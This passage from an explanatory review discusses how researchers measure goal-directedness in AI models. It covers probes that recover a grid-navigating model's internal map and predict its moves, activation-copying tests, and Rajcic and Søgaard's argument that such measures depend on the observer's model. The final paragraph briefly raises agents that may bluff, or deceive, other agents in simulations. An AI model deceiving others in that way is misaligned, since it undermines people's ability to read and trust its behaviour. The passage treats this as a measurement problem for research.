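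Arghal and colleagues could then check whether a bad move made sense given the model's mistaken map of the grid. For example, if the model represented the goal as one square too far left, its move might be wrong for the real grid but right for the model's map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were optimal for the map the probe had recovered. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

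This conclusion needs some caution. With only four possible moves, some would match a mistaken map by chance. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal for the recovered map, but about 87 per cent were optimal for the real grid. If the recovered map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect it to predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues think the probe may have lost information by choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal when the model's representation was vaguer. When they allowed several possible positions, the recovered maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier to fit any move.

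Other probes were used to predict what the model would do next. The best probe identified the next move 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned about the grid, compared with 41.5 per cent before it reasoned and 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time from the model's activity before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

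A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether such information affects the model's move, Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying it at only one of the three layers they tested never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying it at every layer did. They conclude that no single tested layer contains the information that determines the move, and that it may be spread across many layers.

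The study also assumes the model's goal is the one in its instructions and uses the probes to look for beliefs. This is a reasonable approach when both are unknown, but the probes then don't independently show what the model is trying to do, since an agent that wanted to *avoid* the goal square would also need to represent where it was.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavioural nor internal measures of goal-directedness can be objective. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticise one by MacDermott and others, on which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising for that goal.

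Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally useless for getting cheese, so searching for it looks the same as wandering at random. MacDermott and others proved that their measure of goal-directedness gives a score of zero for a goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the mouse would then score zero however it behaved, so the score doesn't show that it isn't after cheese.

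A mouse that wants cheese may behave just like an indifferent one in a maze without cheese. But a defender of behavioural measures can add some cheese and watch again, since the two mice would behave differently in some maze. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that a method by Everitt and others may help with agents that lack the ability to reach a goal. The method first estimates what an agent can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities for a given task.

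Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it accept cream cheese, or cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow? Each of these questions can be tested, much as Langosco and colleagues tested an agent with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, but there are always more distinctions to test. Amin and Singh's theorem doesn't solve this, because the experimenter has to list the possible states first. If the list has only one entry for cheese, no experiment based on it can show that the mouse prefers cheddar.

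Measuring goals from a system's internals is difficult because different systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

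They acknowledge that the result may reflect the limits of their classifiers. A network's weights determine how it responds to any input, so someone could often discover its task by running it on examples, even if a classifier can't identify the task from the weights. The result is also weak evidence against probes like Arghal and colleagues', which use the activity of a single model and don't have to work on any other. But it is a reason not to assume that a probe trained on one system will work on another.

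Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that an agent may not represent its goal fully. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. An astronaut might set out for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. If a goal is an outcome, such a partial representation isn't a failure of internal measurement, because a probe that finds a representation of something yellow may have correctly found the content of the mouse's goal-state.

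The agent may also not represent the outcome at all. El-Gaby and others studied mice whose neurons tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, a researcher who looks only for a representation of the goal may find nothing.

From these difficulties, Rajcic and Søgaard infer that when we measure goal-directedness, we learn only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. The answer does depend on the model, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. The length of a coastline depends on the scale we use, but once we have chosen a scale, we can still get the length wrong. Similarly, once we have distinguished "the coin" from "the end of the level", anyone can move the coin and see where the agent goes. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that such measures can be useful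 if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only in suitable settings.

One proposal is to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, instead of trying to measure their goals directly. In its example, one mouse sees another move away from the cheese. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Calculating what each mouse should do when both reason about each other quickly becomes impractical, and a simulation avoids the calculation. But someone watching the simulation still has to decide whether the mouse was bluffing. The observer could let the same mouse search for cheese alone, when it has nobody to deceive. If it then goes straight to the cheese, its sense of smell is probably fine.
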